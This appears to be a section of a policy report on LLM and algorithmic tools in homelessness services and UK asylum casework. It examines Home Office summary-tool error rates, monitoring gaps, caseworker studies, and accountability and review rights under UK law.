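None of these projects has published evidence that fewer people became homeless or that anyone found a better home. Arundel (2025), in *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact*, argues that homelessness services should get such evidence before AI tools become embedded in them. Arundel wrote it for the Centre for Homelessness Impact, a British organisation that promotes the use of evidence in the sector. He is optimistic about the technology and cites a World Bank trial in Nigeria in which pupils made large gains with an AI tutor. But he also cites a trial in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 per cent more productive, when they had taken 19 per cent longer. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust staff's own estimates of the time they save.

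The centre was running two trials of its own in October 2025. One tests an intervention that uses machine learning to predict who is at risk of homelessness. This is a predictive risk score, not LLM advice, and Arundel reports no results. People flagged by the model presumably receive some kind of help, so the trial can't show how much the prediction contributed to a good result unless a comparison group gets the same help without the prediction.

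The other trial tests a chatbot that advises people about housing problems before they reach a crisis. It assesses a person's situation, offers advice drawn only from trusted sources such as Shelter, Citizens Advice and government guidance, and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The person at risk acts on the advice without going through a caseworker. The trial will measure whether the chatbot reduces the number of homelessness duties owed, meaning cases in which a council must by law help someone who is homeless or about to be.

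This measure is much closer to what clients need than minutes saved, but it could mislead in both directions. The number falls if a tenant uses the chatbot to stop an unlawful eviction and so doesn't need the council, but it would also fall if poor advice persuaded people that they had no claim. It rises if a tenant learns from the chatbot that the council must help her and sends the letter the chatbot drafted, even though the chatbot has served her well. The researchers could separate these possibilities by asking a sample of people in both groups where they were living a year later.

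### Two tools in asylum decisions

The best-documented tools in use belong to the UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat-style tool that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Caseworkers use both when deciding whether to grant asylum. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by Open Rights Group in October 2026, identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions.

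The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Some caseworkers used a tool while others worked without it, and all logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Country policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
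| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey answers analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue to use it | 65% | 54% |

With ACS, caseworkers took 32 per cent less time to review transcripts, which implies an average of roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. Caseworkers made about two-thirds of the APS time saving while writing the decision and the rest before the interview. The comparison groups make these figures more credible than users' estimates alone. But caseworkers recorded the times themselves, and the Home Office chose the participating offices for their availability, so they may not have been typical.

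It isn't clear how ACS saves 23 minutes, since ministers say that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before they decide. Illingworth points out that the time is saved on reviewing the transcript, and concludes that ACS saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record. His conclusion may be too strong. Users told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory and showed them the basis of the claim, and people often read a long document faster when they know what it is about. Caseworkers returning to a case after some weeks might also read the summary instead of rereading the transcript. The evaluation didn't measure how much of each transcript caseworkers read, so it can't show which explanation is right.

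### What the pilots could show about decisions

The Home Office found no sign that either tool made decisions better or worse. Its reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found that similar proportions met the required standard with and without the tools. They didn't link any of the failed decisions to ACS. The evaluation doesn't give the sample sizes, and the samples may have been too small to reveal a serious problem. If 75 per cent of decisions met the standard without ACS and only 65 per cent with it, a standard statistical test would miss that drop about half the time, even if the reviewers had checked all 334 and 95 logged cases.

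In the pilot, technical specialists read every ACS summary before a caseworker could see it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled the affected claims in the usual way. The finding about decision quality therefore applies to summaries that the specialists had already approved.

Users' opinions of ACS were mixed. In the survey, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. About six of the 26 respondents (23 per cent) weren't fully confident in it, a figure that Open Rights Group repeats. Some interviewees said they saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

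No interviewee thought the summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that it had no influence, since advice swayed people in the hiring experiment even when they had a low opinion of it. The evaluators also looked for unequal effects. For ACS, they found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every group. Nobody appears to have published a test like Rickman's of how ACS treats gender or nationality.

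APS users reported that 82 per cent of their queries produced enough information and references. The evaluation doesn't provide an error rate established by experts, which would be more useful because a wrong answer about a country could recur in the claims of many people from that country. APS requires caseworkers to open the full policy note, so they may notice a mistake if they read it closely.

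The evaluation stated its limits and recommended that any rollout include close monitoring early on and a full evaluation after deployment.

### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers had access to APS from July 2025 and to ACS from April 2026. Open Rights Group spent six months finding out how the ministry was monitoring the tools, with help from the MPs Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, who put questions to ministers.

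*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news report by Electronic Immigration Network, gives the results of checks by Home Office experts on 203 live summaries between April and July 2026. At the first stage, 22 per cent of the summaries failed. The experts examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 failed, about 15 per cent of the original 203. Open Rights Group describes both percentages as significantly higher than the 9 per cent that specialists removed in the pilot.

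The pilot and live results are hard to compare because the ministry seems to have changed the test. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In live use, according to a freedom of information reply quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if experts judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. An accurate but useless summary could fail the new test and might have passed the old one. The experts also score relevance, which covers whether the most important facts are missing, but a summary can't fail on relevance alone. Omissions, the main problem in Gemma's summaries of women, could therefore go uncounted. The true share of seriously flawed summaries might be lower or higher than 22 per cent.

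Open Rights Group also states that experts checked just 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated from April to July. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many there were, so the figure relies on an estimate. Illingworth explains that the ministry handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months. But ACS became operational on 27 April, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). Three months at the same rate would give about 53,000 cases and a share of 0.4 per cent, and the share would be higher if some of those cases produced no summary. It would still be below 1 per cent unless the tool wrote fewer than about 20,000 summaries.

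Checking only a small share of the summaries doesn't make the failure rate unreliable. If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, the true rate at the first stage is probably between about 17 and 28 per cent, however many summaries the tool produced. But so small a check can't protect individual claimants. If 22 per cent of 50,000 summaries would fail, caseworkers received about 11,000 bad ones, and the experts found 45. Caseworkers now have to notice the problems themselves, whereas in the pilot a specialist would have stopped a bad summary before a caseworker read it.

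The Home Office relies on caseworkers to catch errors in ACS summaries. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers can't use ACS to decide a claim, that they must read all the evidence and that routine quality checks ask whether they have considered every document. Those checks apply to interviews and decisions but, Illingworth reports, not to the summary. Caseworkers can also report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If close to one summary in seven was unfit for use, such a low number suggests that caseworkers either didn't notice most of the errors or didn't think them worth reporting.

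Monitoring of APS has weakened since the rollout. In April 2026, Norris said that experts were still testing it with the team that writes the country notes. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. The ministry logs caseworkers' questions and can audit them, but Open Rights Group found no ongoing check on the tool's replies.

The Home Office responded in late October, after Open Rights Group published a wider report on AI in immigration control. The ministry said that trained specialists make asylum decisions and that AI only helps them process interview records and country information, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which cites the Guardian. It also said it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results. Those results could settle much of the dispute if they include the number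 of summaries, how experts chose their sample and the reasons for each failure.

### Faster decisions and poor ones

Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. It calculates that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time between interview and decision rose by 29 per cent. These figures show that minutes saved in a pilot are a poor guide to how soon a claimant gets a decision. A claim can wait in a queue for weeks, so saving 23 minutes of working time would barely affect the average. Staffing or policy may have changed, so the figures don't show that ACS caused the delays.

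Decisions were often poor before ACS arrived. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reviewed their quality in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), using evidence gathered between June and December 2025, when caseworkers had APS but not yet ACS. He found that the main offices had missed their quality targets for over two years. The target was for at least 75 per cent of interviews and decisions to receive one of the top two scores. He attributed the decline in quality partly to managers' focus on numbers, rushed recruitment and shortened training.

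His findings can support either side. A tired or badly trained caseworker will miss things in a 50-page transcript, and a good summary might help her find them. But if her office rewards the number of decisions, she also has a reason to read the summary and skim the transcript, and the ministry's safeguard depends on her not doing that. A trial could test this by planting a clear error in some summaries of closed cases and counting how many caseworkers, working at their normal pace, caught it by checking the transcript.

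### What claimants are told

Asylum claimants aren't told that a model has summarised their interview. Turley wrote in August 2026 that they "are not specifically told AI has been used", and Illingworth quotes a Home Office reply confirming that claimants in the pilot weren't told either. The ministry explained in a parliamentary answer, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that it doesn't give claimants details of any of its processes or tools, and that adding AI hasn't changed this. This policy is less reasonable for ACS than for a spellchecker, because ACS selects which parts of a person's account a caseworker reads first.

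Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit of their accuracy in live use and publish the findings. It also wants Tuckett's inspectorate to examine the tools. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit and, according to Illingworth, says the tools are still in early deployment.

Because claimants aren't told that ACS was used, the Home Office also gets less information about the tool's errors. A woman whose claim fails might see from the refusal letter that the caseworker overlooked an arrest she had described at length. She could raise this on appeal, but she wouldn't know to ask whether the summary had left it out, and the Home Office would have no reason to record an ACS error. Tuckett had already found that the asylum service learned too little from its mistakes, and suggested passing lessons from appeals back to the people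 who make the first decisions.

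## What staff, managers and clients say and do

Interviewing caseworkers or watching them work can show why they reported so few errors in asylum summaries, which the Home Office's figures can't. It can also reveal workarounds and unwritten rules. But these studies have only 13 to 75 participants each, so they can't show how common a habit is or how it affects clients.

### Who may come back into the shelter

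*Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 months of work with staff at the Calgary Drop-In Centre, an emergency shelter in Canada. Nearly 7,000 people use the shelter in a year, and about 500 sleep there on an average night. Sixteen staff took part, including security, housing, health and IT workers. The researchers interviewed staff, held three design sessions with them and observed five meetings of the committee that reviews bans from the building. The researchers and staff designed a tool that displays existing records. It contains no LLM and makes no predictions, so the study is relevant to LLM advice only for what it shows about what staff wanted from data and what they refused.

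Staff call a ban a "bar". It shuts a client out of a warm building in a city with dangerously cold winters. The mildest bars may last 24 hours and the most serious can last for months, for example after a minor fight and after someone has used a weapon, respectively. Every Thursday, the committee reviews the past week's bars in the two most serious categories, which usually involve 20 to 40 clients. A two-hour meeting leaves three to six minutes for each client, though some meetings run longer.

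Before the new tool, a committee member had to search 23 pages of the shelter's database while colleagues lost track of which client they were discussing. The tool put a client's photo, housing status, past bars from the shelter and staff logs on one projected page, with a chart of the client's visits. Members read the page and discuss what happened. They can keep the bar, change its length or category, lift it, or replace it with a condition such as speaking to a supervisor before returning. If they can't agree, they vote.

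The logs they read are often poor evidence. In one, the writer recorded that a client was unhappy with them and spat, but not whether the spit landed on anyone. In another case, a client was barred for harming staff, although the log described only an attempt. Some writers use words like "belligerent" without saying what the client did.

Even a clear log can leave out the most important information. In one incident, a woman gave a man a knife and he stabbed another client. A committee member wanted to know what control she had over him, whether she was connected to a gang, and what might have happened to him if he had refused. The records didn't cover any of this. An LLM summary could have described the stabbing accurately and still given the committee no reason to ask about the woman. Colleagues who know the people involved may be able to supply the missing information. One interviewee said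 the best decisions came from the conversation after everyone had looked at the data.

### What staff would leave to data

Staff largely resisted even keyword summaries and counts of past bars, and preferred to read the logs themselves, though the researchers had expected them to want the logs condensed. This is evidence against assuming that staff with three minutes per client will welcome a summary. They might have judged an LLM's summary differently, because it can be far more useful than a list of keywords. Staff also accepted some processing of the logs. One staff member said that the chart made it obvious when a client with no history of bad behaviour had received a severe bar, which they would previously have accepted without question.

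Staff would leave more to data for some decisions than for others, a range Masrani and colleagues call the "data-outsourcing continuum". For decisions about barring clients from the shelter, staff wanted data only as a starting point. For other work they wanted automatic alerts, for instance when a client recorded as housed still came to the shelter two or three times a day. A worker could then ask whether the client was short of food or had trouble with a roommate.

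Choosing which team should support a client was among the decisions interviewees were most willing to leave to a computer. One interviewee described rules for allocating staff time, rather than housing, that a computer could apply without discussion. New clients would go to workers who try to house people within their first 21 days at the shelter. Long-term shelter users who had been barred or had drug poisonings a certain number of times would get case management, and occasional visitors would go to a housing desk.

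The evidence of willingness comes mainly from that one person, who also gave some of the strongest warnings against reducing clients to their records. The interviewee's trust in data depended on the decision, which a general survey question about trust would have missed. The same interviewee had said elsewhere that staff sometimes bar people for normal reactions to the stress of living in a shelter. This is a weakness in the proposed automatic rules, which would count those bars. Under these rules, being barred more often would bring a client extra help, but it could count against the client in a ranking for housing.

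All seven people interviewed at the end liked the tool, although they were talking to the researchers who had designed it with them. Use declined slightly as new members joined the committee. The study didn't measure whether bars became fairer.

### Caseworkers try an LLM

In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), Tan, Soh and colleagues observed caseworkers using an LLM on material from their own cases. In November 2023, 27 staff from two government-funded agencies in a Southeast Asian country helped design a tool based on GPT-4. In May 2024, another 24 staff from one of the agencies, which supports families, tried it on anonymised files. They entered notes about a client and chose an output, such as a formatted report, a risk assessment or a treatment plan.

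Staff were happiest with the reports, and three said they could copy and paste the results. Newer staff valued help with unfamiliar methods. One had no formal training in cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour, and said the tool gave her some idea of where to start. Supervisors thought the tool could suggest questions to ask junior colleagues. Another worker said it could help him move a case forward without consulting his supervisor. That would save time but also remove a chance for someone experienced to spot a bad plan.

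The tool made some significant mistakes. When one worker tested it on a case of family conflict, it left out the risk of violence, which the agency puts first in any assessment. It suggested therapy to one client who, his caseworker thought, couldn't follow it, and a family workshop to another who was reluctant to accept outside help. The caseworkers noticed the problems with these suggestions because they knew the clients. Someone who relied on the tool because she was unfamiliar with the therapy would have found it harder to tell if the therapy plan itself was poor.

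Staff disagreed about how serious this danger was. The centre's director worried that staff might lose the ability to make assessments. Others thought face-to-face work would soon expose anyone who followed the tool blindly, and one senior worker said the result would visibly be "just a mess". The worker might learn something from that, but only after the client had received the bad plan.

Each session lasted 45 to 60 minutes, so Tan and colleagues could record participants' expectations about losing skills but could not measure any actual loss. Junior and senior staff were also in the same groups, which may have discouraged juniors from admitting how much they would copy.

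Therapists had similar hopes and somewhat different fears. In *Clinical Social Workers' Perceptions of Large Language Models in Practice* (Báez, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinical social workers discussed a case with the help of ChatGPT, watched a video of a client using it and gave interviews. They valued it for administration and as a source of ideas, but worried about confidentiality, lost nuance and its limited ability to convey empathy. According to Fordham Graduate School of Social Service, where one of the researchers teaches, the social workers questioned even high-quality output if it seemed to weaken the relationship with a client or put the client at risk. Therapy depends heavily on that relationship, so a housing officer who sees dozens of people a day might accept more automation.

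### Managers who set the rules for housing

The people who decide whether to introduce a tool may never use it with a client. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, interviewed 13 people who influence how Los Angeles matches homeless people to housing. In each interview, which lasted about an hour, they demonstrated an algorithm, not an LLM, that uses past records to estimate which type of help would get a person out of homelessness. The algorithm then places the person in a first-come, first-served queue for that type of help. It was expected to help about 300 more people leave homelessness than past practice did, if staff always followed it.

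By the end of the interview, 12 of the 13 participants thought AI could improve matching in some way, and most wanted a person to remain involved. None had become more negative. But an AI specialist had just shown them charts of the algorithm's benefits, so their enthusiasm might not last through a year of using it.

Interviewees knew a great deal about why the records were unreliable. Clients know that a high VI-SPDAT score can lead to housing, and their case managers want to see them housed, so some answers get "fluffed up", as one interviewee put it. The records could also list the same disability and chronic illness categories for someone with a prosthetic leg and asthma as for someone with schizophrenia and severe lung disease. Another interviewee said that if a politician called about a particular client, staff had to do what the politician wanted, whatever the client's score. A model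 trained on past placements would treat the resulting match like any other.

The managers also disagreed about what fairness required. Some wanted racial groups to receive permanent supportive housing at equal rates, and others wanted them to leave homelessness at equal rates. The difference matters in Los Angeles, where a committee found that Black clients received this housing at rates equal to or higher than other groups but returned to homelessness much more often. Earlier research found that one policy is very unlikely to achieve both kinds of equality. A caseworker who asks an LLM for a fair ranking without specifying which kind of equality she means leaves that choice to the model.

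Some of the managers wanted AI to do something more modest than automated matching, such as finding every home a client qualifies for or warning a caseworker that a form was missing. An LLM might help with both tasks, and staff could check its answers against the eligibility rules.

### Stated caution and actual habits

The most widely shared hope is that AI will reduce paperwork, and many social workers already use it for that. UT Austin's *Moritz Center for Societal Impact releases full findings from national AI survey* reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents to a national survey of US social workers used AI in their current role, mostly for letters, reports and other documents, though people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also used it for clinical documentation and to help plan work with clients. The survey's report describes the profession as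 cautious, but a social worker who sincerely opposes letting AI judge clients can still accept an assessment it drafted, including the judgements in it.

The newest staff gain the most from a model's suggestions but are the least able to judge them, so the hope for a second opinion conflicts with the fear of losing skills. Asking supervisors to review the suggestions would help only if new staff still brought their cases to supervision.

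Several Los Angeles managers hoped that AI would reduce the effect of individual staff members' biases. One feared that staff would treat a suggestion as a rule, because people who are stressed and short of time tend to assume that a guideline was written for past reasons they don't know about. Decisions would then become more consistent, but a caseworker would find it harder to make an exception for a client who needed one.

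In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Staff may sincerely promise to check the output, but their confidence that they would notice a bad suggestion is therefore weak evidence that they would. The results support the supervisors who warned against over-reliance more than the colleagues who expected bad advice to be obvious. An agency could compare what staff say with what they do by asking them how often they make corrections and counting how many drafts they save unchanged.

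### Between the score and the client

Pelle Tracey, a former social worker, studied a housing algorithm from the viewpoint of frontline staff and clients. Tracey spent hundreds of hours at a soup kitchen and outreach centre in Philadelphia between 2022 and 2024, and interviewed 75 staff, volunteers and people who were or had been homeless. The Philadelphia Citizen's *Housing for the Homeless Shouldn’t Be a Competition* presents some of the findings. Philadelphia's coordinated entry system relies on questionnaire scores, not an LLM.

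A client's chances depend on work that staff do before the algorithm runs. The length of time someone has been homeless can affect priority, but the city's database records a shelter stay only if the shelter takes part. A man who sleeps outside needs regular contact with outreach workers to prove how long he has been there, and they have to find him. Leon, a 25-year-old who slept outside, told Tracey, "You've got to have a record of being homeless." An LLM summary of a file with few recorded contacts could easily make someone like him look newly homeless.

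Staff have less influence over the match itself. Tracey found that the system mechanically assigns people with high scores to vacancies, even when the programme is a poor fit. The policy memo *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) draws on research by Tracey and Patricia Garcia into how frontline workers put such systems into practice.

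Coordinated entry complicates that demand because one of its benefits was reducing the influence of individual organisations. Before it, people applied to each non-profit separately, and a provider could more easily reserve places for clients it already knew. A city administrator told Tracey that the new arrangement was "immensely more supportive and fair". Workers with more power to correct bad matches could also use it to favour particular clients, so their decisions might need checking too.

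Tracey suggests giving staff and clients more say in matches. She also suggests allocating some homes by length of homelessness or by lottery, so that people whose questionnaire scores understate their need still have a chance. Clients could explain their situation in their own words, which would help someone with one extremely serious problem, who can now score lower than someone with several mild ones. But staff would have much more to read and might ask an LLM to summarise it, which would bring back the risk of omissions.

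### What homeless people say

Few studies examine clients' views, and most of the available evidence concerns scores rather than LLM advice. Johnston and colleagues describe two earlier studies of housing algorithms in use. Kuo and colleagues (2023) asked frontline workers and homeless people about a tool that ranked clients using government records rather than clients' own answers to a questionnaire. Tang and colleagues (2024) held workshops with both groups using "AI Failure Cards", which explained an algorithm's failures and invited people to respond to them.

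The homeless people Tracey quotes were concerned with whether the system rewarded honesty. Andre, a 60-year-old who had used shelters on and off for nearly ten years, said that anyone who "tells the absolute truth" is given low priority. Philadelphia hides how its system works so that people can't manipulate it, but they guess anyway. Some exaggerate their problems, while others hide an addiction because they fear it will disqualify them, although admitting it might have raised their score. Secrecy therefore probably makes some answers less accurate.

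In Los Angeles, a woman named Jones learned that her VI-SPDAT score was too low for housing and repeatedly asked her case manager why. "He didn't know," she told The Markup (*L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Unhoused Black and Latino People*, 2023). Managers there disagreed about whether to tell clients even their place in a queue. One said that people would be less willing to deal with the government if they knew they might wait ten years. Another worried that a client who expected a home soon would stop seeing a mental health worker. A third also had doubts, but said she would want to know if she were homeless.

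Richie, who was looking for housing for himself and his pregnant wife in Philadelphia, told Tracey that homeless people have no voice in the system. Some former clients influence policy. Vox (2024) profiles Reba Stevens, a prominent advocate in Los Angeles who was homeless for 21 years before she got a housing voucher in 2000. Two of the 13 policymakers in the Los Angeles interviews had also been homeless. They can all speak from experience, but they can't represent someone who is waiting for a decision now and may be afraid to complain.

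Research on clients and LLM advice could begin with what clients are willing to disclose. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes interviews with 44 people in the United States and India, including applicants, about refusals of housing assistance, but the researchers chose cases without algorithms. Báez and colleagues interviewed only social workers. Neither research team asked clients whether they would tell a caseworker less if they knew that a model would summarise the conversation. Someone who already leaves an addiction off a questionnaire might also not mention it to a caseworker who is recording the conversation, and even an accurate summary would then omit it.

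## Who answers for an advised decision

Accountability for a decision about a client has three parts: someone can explain the decision, someone has to answer for it, and the client can get it corrected. An accountability gap exists when a decision harms a client and nobody can both explain it and answer for it. LLM advice can weaken all three parts, even when a caseworker signs every decision.

The explanation can fail because a model writes convincing reasons on request, so a refusal letter it drafts may give good grounds that the caseworker never considered. Responsibility becomes unclear when several people shaped the decision and each can blame another. Clients who don't know that a model was involved, such as the asylum claimants whose interviews the Home Office summarises, will find it hard to get mistakes corrected. A correction may not last if a reviewer overturns a refusal but leaves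 a faulty summary on the file, where the next caseworker will read it.

### One refusal and six parties

Suppose Walter, a single adult, applies to an English council for housing. The council's main duty to secure housing for him depends on whether he has "priority need". He would qualify if poor health made him significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person would be if homeless. His file contains a hospital letter about a heart condition and two falls. The council's LLM summary mentions the heart condition but wrongly states that he has no trouble getting about. A caseworker with eight files to finish that day relies mainly on the summary and decides that Walter isn't vulnerable enough. The model drafts the refusal and she approves it.

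| Party | What they know | What they keep | What others can make them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | His falls, but not that a model was involved | The refusal letter | Nothing, but any challenge has to come from him |
| Caseworker | How much of the file she read | A short case note and her approval | Explain her reasons; face discipline |
| Manager | How many cases each caseworker has, and why | Performance figures and quality checks | Account for staffing and supervision |
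| Council | Which tool it bought and what it told staff to do | The contract, a risk assessment and perhaps the summary | Review the decision, defend an appeal, pay compensation |
| Software supplier | The instructions and model behind the summary | Technical logs, for a limited time | Whatever the contract requires, plus some data protection duties |
| Funder | What it paid for and the results it expected | Progress reports with totals | Very little about a single case |

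Walter is the person most likely to spot the mistake, because he remembers falling, but he sees only the letter. The supplier could check whether its instructions caused the error, but it doesn't know there was one. The manager could explain why the caseworker had so little time, but Walter's file doesn't mention it. All six could answer every question honestly without anyone discovering what went wrong.

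The most important record is the summary, which a reviewer could compare with the hospital letter in a few minutes. If the council didn't save it, running the model again might not help, because the new summary might include the falls even if the original left them out.

Even the supplier may be unable to explain why the model made the error. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, describes widespread acceptance that automated decisions using AI can't be fully explained. It also cites a February 2025 credit-scoring ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which requires an organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". UK courts don't have to follow the ruling but may find it persuasive. Walter needs the council to tell him that the caseworker relied on a summary that was wrong about his mobility, which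 is simpler than explaining the model's inner workings.

### The moral crumple zone

When a caseworker's name is on a refusal, she is the easiest person to blame. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

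One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A pipe clogged, the reactor shut down and a relief valve stuck open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that managers had ignored the clogging for weeks and that the designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

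Walter's caseworker is in a similar position, since a fluent summary doesn't show what it has got wrong. But she could have opened the hospital letter, while the operators had no gauge to consult. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether she had time to open it, whether anyone had warned her that summaries contain errors, and whether her manager would have accepted a slower pace. Elish studied industrial and transport accidents and their press coverage, not casework, so her concept identifies a risk for caseworkers but doesn't show how often they take the blame.

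The opposing view is that responsibility must stay with the worker and the organisation, because otherwise nobody holds it. A model can't lose a job, pay compensation or sincerely apologise. If a caseworker could excuse a bad refusal by pointing to the model's summary, she would have less reason to check the next one, and her council would have less reason to buy a better tool. The supplier has never met the client and doesn't decide who gets housing. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), an ICO director said that their autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

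The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the opposing view treats the worker and the organisation as one party, while Elish separates them. The council chose the tool, set the caseload and decided whether to keep the summaries, so it had enough control to answer for the refusal. The caseworker controlled only how she used her ten minutes. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones, so making each caseworker answer for every error would punish people for failing at something most can't do. But if she had noticed that the summary didn't match the letter and had approved the refusal anyway, she couldn't blame the tool.

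In *Bridges* (2020), a case about police use of facial recognition, the manufacturer wouldn't disclose the details needed to test its software for bias. The Court of Appeal accepted that the manufacturer might have commercial reasons, but held that the police force still had to meet its own duty to consider equality and couldn't delegate it. Shoosmiths report that the same duty covers a council's automated decisions. They add that the UK has no statutory rule making AI suppliers disclose such details, so a council has to require disclosure in its contract if it wants to be able to examine a tool it must answer for.

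### Reviews of homelessness decisions in England

*Part VII Homelessness* of the Housing Act 1996 lets applicants ask for a review of certain council decisions, including whether they are eligible for help and what duty the council owes them. The council's decision to refuse Walter is about what it owes him, so he can ask for a review. Shelter's *Internal review process* explains that the council doesn't have to carry one out unless he asks. If the review goes against him, he can appeal to the county court on a point of law, which *Chapter 19* of the government's homelessness guidance covers.

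A good review should catch the faulty summary, because the reviewing officer has to consider the case afresh and can read the hospital letter. Shelter's *Procedure for internal reviews of homelessness decisions* describes a "minded to" notification. If the reviewer finds a flaw in the original decision but still intends to refuse, the council must first tell the applicant why and let them respond. Walter would then learn what the caseworker had missed. But this depends on the reviewer noticing the flaw, and a reviewer who starts from the same summary may miss it too.

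Bains, a housing solicitor, makes this his main argument against careless use of AI, in an article also published as Mondaq's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* (2025). Under the law, the reviewing officer should reconsider the case actively and independently, and he argues that this safeguard becomes a formality if the officer hands part of the judgement to AI. Applicants may not be able to see how the council decided, and a tool trained on old housing decisions could repeat the discrimination in them. If the council doesn't disclose that it used AI, advisers and courts may never find out whether a tool influenced the result.

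Bains gives no example of a review in which this happened, so his article is a legal argument, not evidence that reviews have become worse. His point about hidden reasoning applies more to a score than to a summary, because anyone who has both a summary and its source can compare them. His point about disclosure is stronger. A solicitor who knew that a model had summarised Walter's file would ask for the summary and check it against the letter. If she did not know, she would probably argue that the caseworker had given too little weight to Walter's heart condition, and she might lose.

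He proposes five remedies. Councils should tell applicants when they have used AI and make the reasoning available, and qualified officers should keep the duty to review. Independent auditors should test tools for discrimination, and each council should set out how it remains responsible when it uses AI. Parliament and the courts may also need to update procedural rules. Disclosure would help Walter most directly. An audit might reveal a bias like the one Rickman found in Gemma, but it wouldn't correct a false sentence about Walter's mobility.

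Disclosure would have to come early to be useful. Applicants normally have 21 days to ask for a review, while a council can usually take a month to answer a request for personal data. If Walter waited for his file before challenging the refusal, he could miss the deadline. He would do better to ask for the review at once and send his evidence later. If staff disclosed in the refusal letter that they had used an LLM summary, and attached the summary, he would not have to wait to see it.

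Some advised decisions don't qualify for a review. In *Ofori-Addo v Haringey* (2025), as summarised by Doughty Street Chambers, the court confirmed that the Housing Act gives no blanket right to a review of a council's general approach. According to Local Government Lawyer, applicants have no right to this kind of review of a needs assessment or a personal housing plan, but they can sometimes challenge an inadequate assessment by judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The housing ministry's AI Case Workspace drafted personal housing plans. If a draft told Walter to look for a private flat he couldn't afford, and a tired officer approved it, the plan would be harder for him to challenge than the refusal.

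Applicants can also complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, a free service that investigates faults in how councils work. The result can be limited, as in *London Borough of Hackney (25 013 337)*, a case that didn't involve AI. Mr X complained that late replies to two review requests had kept him in unsafe accommodation, and he also asked for somewhere safe to live. Hackney eventually made its decision and agreed to apologise, which counts as answering for a fault, and the ombudsman saw no reason to investigate further.

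### When a person formally approves the decision

UK data protection law gives people special rights over automated decisions, but they can lose those rights if a caseworker approves the decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote these rules, with effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

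The safeguards apply to a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and is made with "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats a refusal of housing support as a legal effect.

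If software had refused Walter without a caseworker, he would have had all four safeguards. Because a caseworker approved the refusal, the council can argue that he has none of them, even though the same false sentence would have led to the refusal either way. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which is about recruitment, says employers can either involve a person meaningfully and fall outside the rules, or leave the decision to the system and apply the safeguards.

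The Act generally prohibits solely automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, unless the person affected explicitly consents or the decision meets strict legal and public-interest conditions. Most homelessness files contain health information, so most homelessness services will keep a caseworker involved, and most of their clients will fall outside the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

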